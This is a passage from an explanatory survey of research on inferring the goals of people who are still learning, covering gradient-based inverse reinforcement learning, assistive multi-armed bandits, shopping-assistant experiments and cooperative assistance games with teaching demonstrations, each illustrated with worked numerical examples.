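For example, suppose someone decides each day whether to cycle or drive to work, and whether to bring lunch or buy it. The parameters are the log-odds of cycling and of bringing lunch, and both start at 0, so each choice is 50–50. At even odds, a small rise in the log-odds raises the probability by a quarter as much, so the slopes are ω₁/4 and ω₂/4. If one update with a step size of 0.4 moves the log-odds to 0.2 and 0.1 (55% and 52.5%), then cycling is worth 2 and bringing lunch is worth 1.

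With a step size of 0.8, the same changes would mean the two are worth 1 and 0.5. The agent can tell that cycling matters twice as much to this person as the other, but not whether the changes are due to strong preferences or large steps. LOGEL, Ramponi and colleagues' algorithm for unknown step sizes, starts with a guess at the step sizes, solves for the weights, uses those weights to find better step sizes, and repeats. Every step size must stay above a small positive number.

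The ambiguity from shaping also remains, because shaping doesn't change the slope. If some combination of the features amounts to shaping, the matrix in the formula has no inverse and many sets of weights fit the data. Ramponi and colleagues then add a penalty on large weights, which selects one set but doesn't show that it is the person's own.

### How noisy estimates affect the weights

The agent usually has to estimate both θ and G from recorded runs. Ramponi and colleagues bound the error in the weights when G is estimated from n runs at each of m updates. The bound falls in proportion to 1/√n, but only part of it falls as m grows. Errors in G don't cancel out over more updates, for the same reason that more data points don't remove the bias caused by measurement error in the explanatory variable of an ordinary regression.

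Estimating θ can be harder, because the evidence lies in small differences between successive policies. In the commuting example, the agent would need to observe about 20,000 choices before the update and another 20,000 after it to measure the shift of 0.2 in the log-odds of cycling with a standard error of 0.02. Few people keep the same habits for that long while they are learning.

The first experiment used a grid world with five regions, whose reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0, and the agent knew the demonstrator's parameters. The agent's estimates of the weights were close to the true values after one update if it had enough runs, or after several updates if it had only five runs of 20 steps each. The part of the error that more updates should not remove had no visible effect.

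When the agent had to estimate the parameters, LOGEL recovered good weights for four kinds of demonstrator, including three that did not follow the gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the demonstrator that followed the gradient, and it needed more updates than LOGEL for two of the other three.

LOGEL also found a useful reward for the simulated hopper, where the earlier method had failed. But the experimenters had chosen LOGEL's features, which for the hopper were the distance moved and the size of the action. LOGEL therefore only had to weigh forward motion against effort, while the earlier method had to learn a reward with a neural network. Some of LOGEL's advantage may come from being given its features.

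### Grouping runs from a moving policy

If the demonstrator changes after every attempt, the agent sees each policy only once. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) divide the runs into groups of B consecutive runs and fit one policy to each group, a method they call bundle behaviour cloning. They then train a neural network to find rewards that would explain the change from each fitted policy to the next. The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of chosen features, but the agent must know the step size.

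A larger group gives more data about an older mixture of policies. Let ε be the most that the policy can change between runs, T the number of steps per run and N the number of policies the agent considers. Sivakumar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least (1 − δ)², the average squared error in the first policy of a group is at most

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(N/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)².

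The middle term shrinks as the group grows, while the other two grow because the policy is moving.

In the experiment, a program learned to cross a 7-by-7 grid over 5,000 runs of 15 steps. With B = 15 and γ = 0.999, the bound's first term alone is about 56,000ε. The error can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.000018. At that rate, no action's probability could change by more than 0.09 over the experiment. A program that learns a task from scratch almost certainly changes more than that, so the method's success must have another explanation.

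A policy trained on the inferred reward collected 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 750 runs were enough to show the rough shape of the reward, though estimates were least certain for squares the demonstrator rarely visited.

Different network weights can also produce the same behaviour, so actions alone don't determine θ. Sivakumar and colleagues reduce this problem by using only the last layer of the fitted networks. The demonstrator's network had 16 hidden units, and assuming 8 or 24 instead made no difference to the result, but assuming 32 cut the average reward to 46.9.

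### Clinicians whose beliefs shift

Chan and colleagues reverse the problem in their study of organ offers. They assume the goal is the patient's survival and infer how experience changes clinicians' beliefs about whether accepting an organ will serve that goal.

Chan and colleagues' model keeps a memory, a list of numbers that summarizes past cases. After each case, a neural network updates the memory using the patient and organ, the decision, and the outcome. A second network turns the memory into a weight for each feature of the next case. The weighted features add up to the perceived benefit of accepting the organ, and a higher benefit makes acceptance more likely. The model uses a simple sum because Chan and colleagues doubt that doctors weigh up anything more complicated at any given moment. The update can take almost any form, so the model can represent a doctor who overreacts to a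 recent death.

In the liver transplant data, the severity score introduced in 2002 was at first the main influence on acceptance, but later became less important. Chan and colleagues suggest that clinicians grew wary of relying on one number, though the growing number of exceptions to the score may also have contributed. In the model, a bad outcome after a rejected offer raised the probability of the next acceptance more than a good outcome did.

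Given a random pair of one accepted and one declined offer, the model ranks the accepted one higher 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a neural network that assumed a fixed policy. Allowing for change improved the predictions, but a fixed policy already accounted for most of what was predictable. The records describe treatment centres, and a centre's policy can change because new doctors arrive, even if no one has learned anything. Chan and colleagues present their account as one plausible explanation of the decisions.

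### When people don't improve by the rule

The demonstrators in the grids and robot simulations were all programs with a fixed reward. For evidence that people learn in a similar way, Ramponi and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Shteingart and Loewenstein. Chan and colleagues cite work by Hertwig and Erev (2009) that fits that claim less well. People starting a task tend to give rare events too much weight, then neglect them once they fail to occur. A new driver may slow down for every parked car in case a child runs out, and a year later pass them at full speed. An agent that treated this change as an improvement would infer that the driver cares little about hitting a child.

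Even someone who does follow the gradient may learn some things faster than others. Suppose the commuter's cycling habits adjust four times as fast as their lunch habits. The changes of 0.2 and 0.1 would then mean that lunch matters twice as much as cycling, the opposite of what the agent inferred.

People also stop improving before they reach their best. If the person in the park example gets stuck at 68%, the divergence between their last two policies is zero, and Jacq and colleagues' formula gives a reward of 0.76 for the park, as though they had finished learning. The earlier improvement gave 1.10, and no shaping can make the two values agree. Similarly, if the commuter stays at 55%, a gradient-based agent that wrongly assumes the step size is still 0.4 lowers its estimate of cycling's value from 2 to about 1 after one period without change, and to 0.2 after nine. LOGEL handles this better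 because it can attribute the pause to a tiny step size and keep its estimate.

Forgetting is a worse problem because it looks like learning in reverse. Suppose the commuter's rate of cycling rises from 50% to 55% and then falls back to 50%. If the agent knows the step sizes, its least-squares estimate of the value of cycling is about 0.01, so it concludes that the person hardly cares whether they cycle. Without the step sizes, it can explain the change about equally well in two ways. The person may like cycling and have partly lost the habit, or they may dislike it and have started cycling more by mistake.

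The commuter may also have liked cycling at first and then stopped liking it. Jacq and colleagues' formula could in principle follow such a change, because it needs only two successive policies and would give the reward that guided the latest improvement. But their algorithm fits one reward to all the stages, so it would blend the old goal with the new one unless someone specified when the goal changed. The record of choices can't show when that happened, because a commuter who has lost the habit and one who has lost interest both go back to driving.

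## Can an agent help a person who is still learning what they want?

An agent that can act may get a person to try something new, instead of having to work with whatever they happen to try. Chan and colleagues designed the assistive multi-armed bandit to study this. In their motivating example, a robot helps someone organize a desk. The person is experimenting with different layouts, and the robot could set up one that improves their posture but that they would not have tried by themselves.

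Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on which arms have been pulled so far and what rewards they gave.
2. The agent sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the agent pulled and receives the reward. The agent never sees the reward.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study the reverse arrangement, in which the person knows their preference in each round and the assistant sees the reward. In the assistive bandit, neither party knows at the start which arm is best. Regret is again measured against always pulling the arm with the highest true average.

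The agent's choices now determine what the person learns. If someone asks for jazz and the agent plays blues, they find out how much they like blues. If the agent never plays jazz, they never find out how much they like jazz, and they make their later suggestions without knowing.

The agent can always match the person's own performance by pulling whichever arm they suggest. It can't beat the best bandit player who sees the rewards, because the person's suggestions contain no more information about the arms than the rewards do.

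### When the person already knows the best arm

Chan and colleagues first consider a noisily optimal person, who knows which arm is best but sometimes suggests another. The probability of suggesting arm i is a fixed number fᵢ, and it is highest for the best arm. The agent pulls whichever arm the person has suggested most often so far. Proposition 1 states that the expected regret, over any number of rounds, is at most

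Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the worse arms, μ* and f* are the average reward and suggestion probability of the best arm, and μᵢ and fᵢ are those of arm i. The agent makes a mistake only when a worse arm has been suggested at least as often as the best one. The probability of this falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the expected number of mistakes stays finite.

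Suppose two arms have average rewards that differ by 1, and the person suggests the better one 60% of the time. The bound on the total loss is 1/(√0.6 − √0.4)², or about 50, and the true loss is only 12 if the agent breaks ties at random. Without help, the person would lose about 400 over 1,000 rounds and keep losing at the same rate. If they suggested the better arm only 51% of the time, the bound would rise to about 5,000, but it would still not grow with the number of rounds.

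In an ordinary bandit, by contrast, any strategy that does reasonably well on every set of arms has regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Helping a noisily optimal person is easier than playing the bandit alone because the person already knows which arm is best, and the agent only has to filter out the noise.

### Giving the person more to go on

A person who is still learning may suggest the wrong arm because they have seen too few rewards from the right one. Chan and colleagues consider a noisily greedy person, who most often suggests the arm with the highest average reward so far. They show in Proposition 2 that some agent can make the person and agent together consistent, which means that their average regret per round goes to zero.

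Their agent pulls every arm infinitely often on a schedule that takes up a shrinking share of the rounds. In all other rounds, it pulls the arm the person has suggested most often. For example, it could take the arms in turn at rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which would use 31 of the first 1,000 rounds and 1,000 of the first million. The person sees the result of every scheduled pull, so the average reward they have seen from each arm approaches the true average, and their most frequent suggestion eventually becomes the best arm. The agent makes up for the person's lack of exploration and smooths out their random mistakes.

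Consistency is a weak guarantee because it doesn't limit how long the pair takes to find the best arm. Suppose the person's early experience is misleading, and they suggest the wrong arm 90% of the time for 1,000 rounds. This agent will then need about 1,000 more rounds of good suggestions before the right arm has been suggested more often than the wrong one.

### How both parties can get stuck

Proposition 3 states that copying the most frequent suggestion is consistent if the best arm eventually becomes the person's most frequent suggestion. Proposition 4 shows that this can fail when the person is a greedy learner, who always suggests the arm that has done best so far.

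Suppose a familiar arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while a new one gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The person first suggests the new arm. If it gives nothing, which happens with probability 0.2, they suggest the familiar arm next. Each arm now has one suggestion, and if the agent breaks ties in favour of the latest one, it pulls the familiar arm. The person learns nothing more about the new arm, so they keep suggesting the familiar one. The pair therefore has at least a 20% chance of losing an average of 0.3 per round forever.

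A greedy person would get stuck in the same way without help, so here the agent only fails to fix the problem. It can also make things worse. Suppose the person pulls an arm at random in one round out of ten. On their own, they would eventually discover that the new arm is better, and from then on they would lose only about 0.015 per round. But an agent that pulls whichever arm the person has suggested most often will keep pulling the familiar one, so the person never gets to try the new arm even though they keep suggesting it.

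In this example, the person's thousandth suggestion is based on the same single disappointing pull as their second, so it adds no new evidence. Standard models of human error would count it as new evidence because they assume that mistakes are independent. Chan and colleagues conclude that a learning person's mistakes reinforce themselves and that the usual noise models do not describe them well.

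### A poor learner can be easy to help

Someone who learns well alone is not necessarily the easiest person to help. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with win-stay-lose-shift, a rule for arms that give a reward of either 1 or 0. The person suggests the arm that was just pulled if it gave a 1, and one of the others at random if it gave a 0.

This rule does badly on its own because the person never settles on one arm. If two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the person leaves the better arm after a fifth of its pulls and the worse arm after half of its pulls. They therefore spend two-sevenths of their time on the worse arm, and over 1,000 rounds they collect about 86 less reward than if they had always pulled the better arm.

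Proposition 5 states that, with the right agent, the pair can achieve the optimal regret for an ordinary bandit. The agent knows which arm it just pulled, so it can tell that the reward was 1 if the person suggests that arm again and 0 if they suggest a different one. It therefore learns every reward before its next choice and can run the best available bandit algorithm. The person's rule doesn't need to be sensible. They could suggest the first arm after every 0 and the second arm after every 1, and the agent would learn just as much.

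The agent must know how to interpret the suggestions, though. When a win-stay-lose-shift person suggests a different arm, this shows only that the last pull gave no reward. They pick the new arm at random, so an agent that treats it as a recommendation will be misled.

### How much the suggestions must reveal

Chan and colleagues use mutual information to generalize this point. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose each of N arms is equally likely to be the best, and the agent pulls a wrong arm at round t with probability at most f(t). Proposition 6 states that the suggestions up to then must contain at least

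(1 − f(t)) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. With 1,024 arms and an error rate of 10%, this is 8 bits. With four arms it is 0.8. With two arms the formula never gives a positive number, so it imposes no requirement. The 1 that is subtracted comes from a rough step in the proof, which matters less when there are many arms.

A corollary applies the same minimum to the information the suggestions contain about the person's observations. The person can only pass on what they have seen, and the agent decides what they see. Chan and colleagues infer that an agent can't achieve logarithmic regret just by working out which arm is probably best and pulling it in every round. It must also make sure the person sees enough of every arm.

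### Training an agent on simulated people

To test these ideas, Chan and colleagues trained agents to help simulated people play a four-armed bandit for 50 rounds. Each arm gave a reward of 1 or 0, and its probability of giving 1 was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Someone who always pulled the best arm would collect a total reward of 40 on average.

The simulated people used five learning rules. Apart from win-stay-lose-shift and Thompson sampling, these were:

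- ε-greedy, which chooses the best arm so far 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random.
- UCL, which favours uncertain arms but chooses with some noise, and which researchers have used to model human behaviour in bandits.
- The Gittins index, which is optimal for a Bayesian player who discounts future rewards.

A sixth simulated person was noisily optimal and knew the rewards from the start. The agent was a recurrent neural network, which has a memory. Its inputs were its own last pull and the person's latest suggestion. The training algorithm used the simulated rewards to improve the network, but the network never received them as input.

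Agents trained for the right rule significantly improved results for every learner except the Gittins player. Win-stay-lose-shift improved most, and its regret fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. The best learner without help had a regret of 3.2.

Chan and colleagues then tested each agent with every kind of person. The table gives the change in total reward over 50 rounds compared with the same person acting alone. The rows are the rules the agent was trained on, and the columns are the rules people used.

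| Agent trained on | ε-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | UCL | Gittins | Noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −0.60 | 3.75 | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 1.17 |
| Thompson | −2.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.51 | −0.77 | 1.24 |
| UCL | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.43 | −0.85 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 |
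| Noisily optimal | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | 1.46 |

The agent that assumed a noisily optimal person made every learner except UCL worse off than if it had done what they asked. Assuming that the person was learning usually worked better, but the agent trained on the Gittins player harmed people who used win-stay-lose-shift or Thompson sampling more than the agent that assumed noisy optimality did. The agent trained on ε-greedy helped all four of the weaker learners, though an ε-greedy person benefited only from that agent.

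Even the agent trained on the Gittins player made that player slightly worse off, although copying every suggestion would have avoided the loss. Chan and colleagues attribute this to their training method, which finds only approximately optimal agents.

Across 12 variants of these rules, regret with help was lower when the first five suggestions revealed more about the best arm, with a correlation of −0.82. People who chose less randomly were generally easier to help.

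### Explore, observe, exploit

In another version of the problem, the agent starts each round by either pulling an arm itself or letting the person pull one. It sees the person's choice only if it gives up its turn, so its behaviour shows when it is gathering information.

The trained agents typically went through three phases. They first pulled all the arms about equally, which gave the person a good idea of the rewards. They then let the person choose for a while, watched which arm the person preferred, and pulled that arm for the remaining rounds. Agents trained to help a noisily optimal person skipped the first phase, since that person had nothing to learn from it.

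Chan and colleagues also tested a version in which the person and the agent took turns. In both versions, agents with the right model reduced the regret of people who followed ε-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift or UCL. Win-stay-lose-shift lost much of its advantage when taking turns, because every choice the agent saw was also a real pull. A person who switched to a random arm to signal a bad result had to accept that arm's reward.

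### Correcting for a dislike of risk

People may also misjudge rewards they have already seen. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulate a person who evaluates arms using cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of choice under risk. The person weighs losses more heavily than gains, values large gains at less than their full amount, and gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In the simulations, the person values a gain at its square root, so an arm that always pays 30 is worth about 5.5 to them, while one that pays 100 half the time is worth at most 5, even though it pays 50 on average.

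Their agent has more information than the one in the original problem. After each pull, it receives a label for the type of reward, such as "small gain", but not how much the person values it. It also has an exact model of how the person distorts rewards and probabilities. In each round, it searches for reward values that would explain the person's past choices given these distortions. It then undoes the reward distortion and pulls the arm with the highest corrected average.

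Koller and colleagues tested this on two bandits with 300 rounds each. In the first, the riskier arm was better on average. The person earned 81.98 alone and 84.12 with help, compared with 100.44 for an unbiased upper-confidence-bound player. The agent closed about an eighth of the gap, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). In the second bandit, the safer arm was better, so the person's caution helped them. They earned 161.41 alone and 159.18 with help, a statistically significant decline. The agent made the person's choices slightly more like the unbiased player's whether or not this increased their reward.

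### When the person can say no

In these versions of the assistive bandit, the agent can pull any arm, and the person never objects to being overruled or stops making suggestions. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) points out that letting the algorithm overrule the person makes sense in many settings, but not in its own medical example. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a compromise in which the system offers a set of actions and the person picks one. A larger set gives the person more control. But the system builds the set from its own estimates of how good each action is, whereas the agent in the assistive bandit has to learn this from the person.

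In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021), the system recommends one arm at a time, such as a type of video, and the user accepts or rejects it. Only the user sees the reward, and only after accepting. Users keep a range of plausible average rewards for each arm and reject an arm only if its whole range lies below that of some other arm.

An early rejection may only mean that the user had a bad first experience, so the system first gives them more experience. It recommends an arm until the user rejects it, moves on to the next, and goes back to the rejected arms later. Once the user has accepted enough recommendations, the system treats their rejections as reliable. It then repeatedly recommends whichever arm has the fewest acceptances, drops any arm the user rejects, and stops when only one is left.

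For a typical user in this model, the number of recommendations needed to find the best arm with probability 1 − δ grows like 1/δ. If the system could see the rewards, it would grow only like ln(1/δ). Reducing δ from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many recommendations instead of 1.5 times as many. The system can't make the user more careful about rejecting arms, so it has to wait for their chance of a mistaken rejection to fall, which happens only as they gain experience. Yao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better.

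In simulations with 20 arms and δ = 1%, their method found the best arm in all 1,000 test problems, using an average of 4,017 recommendations. A leading method that treats acceptances as ordinary rewards stopped after 3,223 but found the best arm only 94.7% of the time, below its 99% target.

### Helping without knowing how the person learns

Agents for the assistive bandit need a model of the person's learning rule, and the cross-tests show that a wrong model can do harm. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes only a limit on how slowly the person learns. The system offers two items at a time and sees which one the user picks. Each item has d features, and its value to the user is a weighted sum of them, but the user doesn't know the weights at first. The user can learn by any method, as long as their estimates become more accurate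 for items similar to those they have already tried.

The system tracks a region containing all the plausible weights. Before using the user's choice between two items to rule out part of this region, it checks whether they have enough relevant experience for the choice to be reliable. If not, it recommends items with features the user has seen least, so that their later choices will be more informative.

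A number γ between 0 and 1/2 is larger when the user learns more slowly or explores more erratically. The system's regret over T rounds grows roughly like d²T^(1/2+γ). With γ close to 0, playing 100 times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round by a factor of ten. With γ = 1/4, the factor is about three. At γ = 1/2, the user's estimates and the system's performance may never converge. The lower bound Yao and colleagues prove grows only like √T, so it is unknown whether a better algorithm could do more for slow learners.

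A person's mistakes may still be a serious problem even if they are certain to shrink. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) also study choices between pairs of options, and assume that the person's error in comparing them at round t is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1). With ρ = 0.75, for example, this limit falls to a tenth of its initial value after 10,000 rounds. They prove that in the worst case any system's regret over T rounds must grow at least like d times the larger of √T and T^ρ, even if it is given ρ. They also give an algorithm whose regret nearly matches this lower bound.

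If the errors shrink at least as fast as 1/√t, then ρ is at most 1/2 and the person's learning does not affect the growth rate. If they shrink more slowly, the bound has the same form as earlier bounds for feedback corrupted by an adversary with the same total error. Cheng and colleagues treat this only as a hint that improving feedback is no easier to learn from than adversarially corrupted feedback, because the earlier results concern different kinds of options. Their worst case also allows the person's errors to mislead the system as much as possible, which errors from ordinary inexperience may not do.

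Another approach is to learn from data how the person learns. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) consider someone operating a robot arm for the first time, who may not realize that it keeps moving after they let go of the control. A neural network predicts how the person's beliefs about the arm change with each observation. These beliefs can't be recorded directly, so Tian and colleagues fit the network to recordings of people's actions, assuming that each action was roughly optimal given what the person believed at the time. The robot then treats the person's beliefs as part of the state of the world and plans actions that will change them.

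In a study with a real robot arm, Tian and colleagues found that this method could help teach people to operate the arm better. The method doesn't assume a particular theory of learning, but it needs recordings of people learning the same task. It also relies on people's actions reflecting their beliefs, so an operator who understands the arm but overshoots for some other reason would look like someone who misjudges how it moves.

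### Preferences that people have not formed yet

A bandit player at least knows what the options are. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that people who ask an AI system for help often don't know which features of a product matter. Someone buying their first hiking boots may never have thought about tread, so asking them how deep it should be won't help until they have learned something about it.

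Saracay and colleagues divide features into three types. People can state a preference about a "search" feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They first need to see examples for an "experience" feature, and they need an explanation for a "credence" feature, such as the type of fabric. In a study of 25 people who imagined buying a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation. A feature's type often differed from person to person.

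They then tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated users. Each user had a target item but initially knew only a few of the features that made it right for them. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant recommended five items, and the user picked one based only on the features they had learned about. When given the user's full preferences in advance, claude-sonnet-4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time. When users were still forming their preferences, they ended up with the target only 27.6% of the time, and no model exceeded 56% for clothes, films or books. Some models mostly asked questions (gpt-5.2 asked a median of nine), which works only for features the user already has a view on. Sometimes the right item was on the list, but the user hadn't learned enough to recognize it.

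The simulated users were easier to help than real ones would be, because a single example or explanation was always enough and they never forgot or changed a preference. Their target was also fixed before the conversation began, so the assistant could help them discover what they wanted but couldn't alter it. The participants in the sweater study had no fixed target, and any preference they stated after seeing the examples counted as a success. The 85% figure therefore doesn't show whether different examples would have led them to a different preference.

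## What changes when the demonstrator knows that the agent is learning?

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes doing a task from showing someone how to do it. In the paper's example, a person cooking a chicken for dinner will usually do it as efficiently as they can. If someone who has never handled raw meat is watching, the cook may make a point of washing their hands where the observer can see.

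Showing takes extra effort, so it makes sense only if the person gains from what the observer learns. Someone who wants an agent's help has a reason to teach it, but if they share the agent with people who want other things, they may also have a reason to mislead it.

### The assistance game

The assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), models a person and an agent who want the same thing. The game starts in a random state with a random reward parameter θ, which describes what the person wants. Both players know how likely each θ is, but only the person sees its actual value. At each step, both see the current state s, the person takes an action a_H, and the agent takes an action a_R. Both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and the next state depends on s and the two actions. The agent can base its choices on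 past states and actions, but not on the rewards.

The person has a reason to teach and the agent has a reason to learn, even though neither is rewarded directly, because a better-informed agent will earn more reward for them both.

To find the best pair of policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the assistance game into a problem with a single decision-maker. They can do this because θ is the only private information in the game. Without this step, the search looks hard because the person's best action depends on how the agent will interpret it, and the best interpretation depends on what the person would have done for other values of θ. General algorithms for cooperative games with private information take doubly exponential time.

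A hypothetical coordinator sees everything except θ. At each step, it gives the agent an action and the person a rule that covers every θ, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The person follows the rule for their own θ, and the coordinator updates its belief about θ from what they do. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. Each state in the POMDP is a pair (s, θ), so 100 world states and 5 possible rewards give 500 states.

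It follows that the agent needs to remember only its belief about θ. There is always an optimal pair of policies in which the agent's actions depend only on the current state and this belief, and the person's depend only on those and θ. However, the agent can calculate its belief only if it knows the rule the person is following. The theorem assumes that the two players coordinate perfectly before the person sees θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan.

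### Ordinary IRL as a best response

An apprenticeship is an assistance game with two phases. The agent first learns while the person demonstrates, then acts alone. In the second phase it can't learn anything more about θ, so its best policy is to maximize the average reward function under its belief.

Suppose the person demonstrates as if no agent existed, always taking the action that earns them the most reward at the time. The agent then earns the most by working out how probable each θ is given the demonstration and maximizing the average reward under those probabilities. The first step is ordinary Bayesian IRL, so IRL is the right method for an agent whose demonstrator ignores it. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some games, once the agent uses IRL, the person can do better by demonstrating something else.

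In their example, a person and an agent make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The agent then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

A person who ignores the agent makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. An agent that sees two staples therefore infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so the agent makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, while 90 of either item would be worth 45.

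Now suppose θ is 0.49. If the person makes two staples, the pair ends up with 92 staples, worth 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. If the person makes one of each, the pair ends up with 51 of each, worth 51. The person gives up 0.02 on their own two items, but the total rises by 4.1. If the agent had already known θ, the total would have been 51.02, only 0.02 higher.

Making one of each is at least as good as making two staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which means θ ≥ 41/92. It is at least as good as making two paperclips when 51 ≥ 92θ, which means θ ≤ 51/92. The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554.

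The agent should then change its interpretation too, since one of each now indicates a range of values of θ instead of exactly 0.5. That range still averages 0.5, so the agent still makes 50 of each. After two staples, the agent's average for θ falls to about 0.22, and it still makes 90 staples. Neither party can gain by changing its policy again. Averaged over every θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because it makes a difference for just 11% of possible preferences.

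### Demonstrations that cover more ground

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a larger apprenticeship. A person steers a robot around a grid while the agent watches, and then the agent takes over from a random square. The reward is a weighted sum of features of each square, and the agent has to learn the weights θ.

The teaching person chooses the path τ that maximizes

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

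Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, and φ_θ is the total that the agent would expect from someone with weights θ. The first term is the reward from the path. The second penalizes paths that would mislead the agent about θ, and η sets the size of the penalty. In one example, a person who ignored the agent went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the agent learned where that square was but little else. A person who was teaching the agent visited both areas of high reward, and the agent's estimate of the rewards across the grid was much more accurate.

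Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features. Teaching reduced the reward the agent lost by not knowing θ, the error in the inferred rewards, and the difference between the behaviour that the true and inferred rewards would produce (p < 0.0001 for all three). The agent used the same IRL algorithm throughout, so the whole improvement came from the demonstrations.

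The algorithm has a setting for how close to optimal it assumes the person is, and the agent lost the least reward at intermediate values. If the agent assumes random behaviour, it learns nothing from a demonstration, but if it assumes perfect behaviour, it can't distinguish between the many rewards that make the same path optimal, so the person can't show it which is right.

### How people show a task

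The people in these simulations were programs that calculated what to teach. To find out whether real people do something similar, Ho and colleagues first defined what a good teacher would do. An observer who thinks that the demonstrator is only doing the task uses Bayes' rule to infer a reward function R from a path j. The teacher anticipates this and chooses a path with probability

P(show j | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | j)^α,

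where a larger α means that the teacher more consistently picks the most informative path.

Suppose there are two routes to goal X, and people who want X take each of them half the time. People who want a different goal, Y, start along the first route 40% of the time and along the second 10% of the time. If the two goals are equally likely, an observer who sees the first route gives X a probability of 0.5/0.9, or 56%. An observer who sees the second route gives X a probability of 83%. A teacher demonstrating X would take the second route 60% of the time with α = 1, and 88% of the time with α = 5.

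In the first experiment, participants recruited online moved through a grid with three possible goals after being told where the reward was. One group earned a bonus for reaching it, while the other earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Ho and colleagues analysed 59 people's choices and, for two of the goals, counted how often each person approached from the direction that best ruled out the other goals. The showing group did so in 1.82 out of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the group just doing the task. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but the showing group still changed direction more often on the way, perhaps to make clearer that they were heading straight for it.

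The second experiment used a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points. The task was to reach a goal tile, but participants in the showing group also earned points when someone else applied what they had learned from the demonstration to a new grid. In data from 58 people, the showing group visited a wider variety of safe tiles and returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the other group. Someone who is only trying to reach the goal has no reason to walk back and forth between two coloured tiles, but an observer who sees this can infer that both are safe.

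Ho and colleagues also gave the recorded paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that every demonstrator is simply doing the task. As in the simulated grid, the algorithm's estimates were closer to the true rewards when it learned from the showing group.

These results show that people can teach by demonstration when they are asked and paid to, but not whether they would do so unprompted. Teaching also required little sacrifice in the second experiment, where extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty and the two groups won about the same number of points. A tired person at work may not take a longer route just to teach a learner.

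### Interpreting an action as a lesson

If the agent knows that the person is teaching, it can learn more from the same actions. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) calls such an agent pragmatic, by analogy with a listener who works out what a speaker means from what they chose to say. In one example, a person wants soup, but the agent believes they want salad. When the person waits one turn, an agent that uses ordinary IRL fails to work out what they want. A pragmatic agent reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

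Their model extends the Boltzmann rule to cover teaching. Let b be the agent's belief about θ, and let Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) be the total reward the pair can expect. The person sees the agent's action a_R and then chooses a_H with probability

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(βQ(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).

The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ).

It then chooses its next action a_R′ to maximize the expected total reward under b′. The value of the person's action includes the effect of this new belief:

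Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γE[Q(s′, b′, a_H′, a_R′; θ)].

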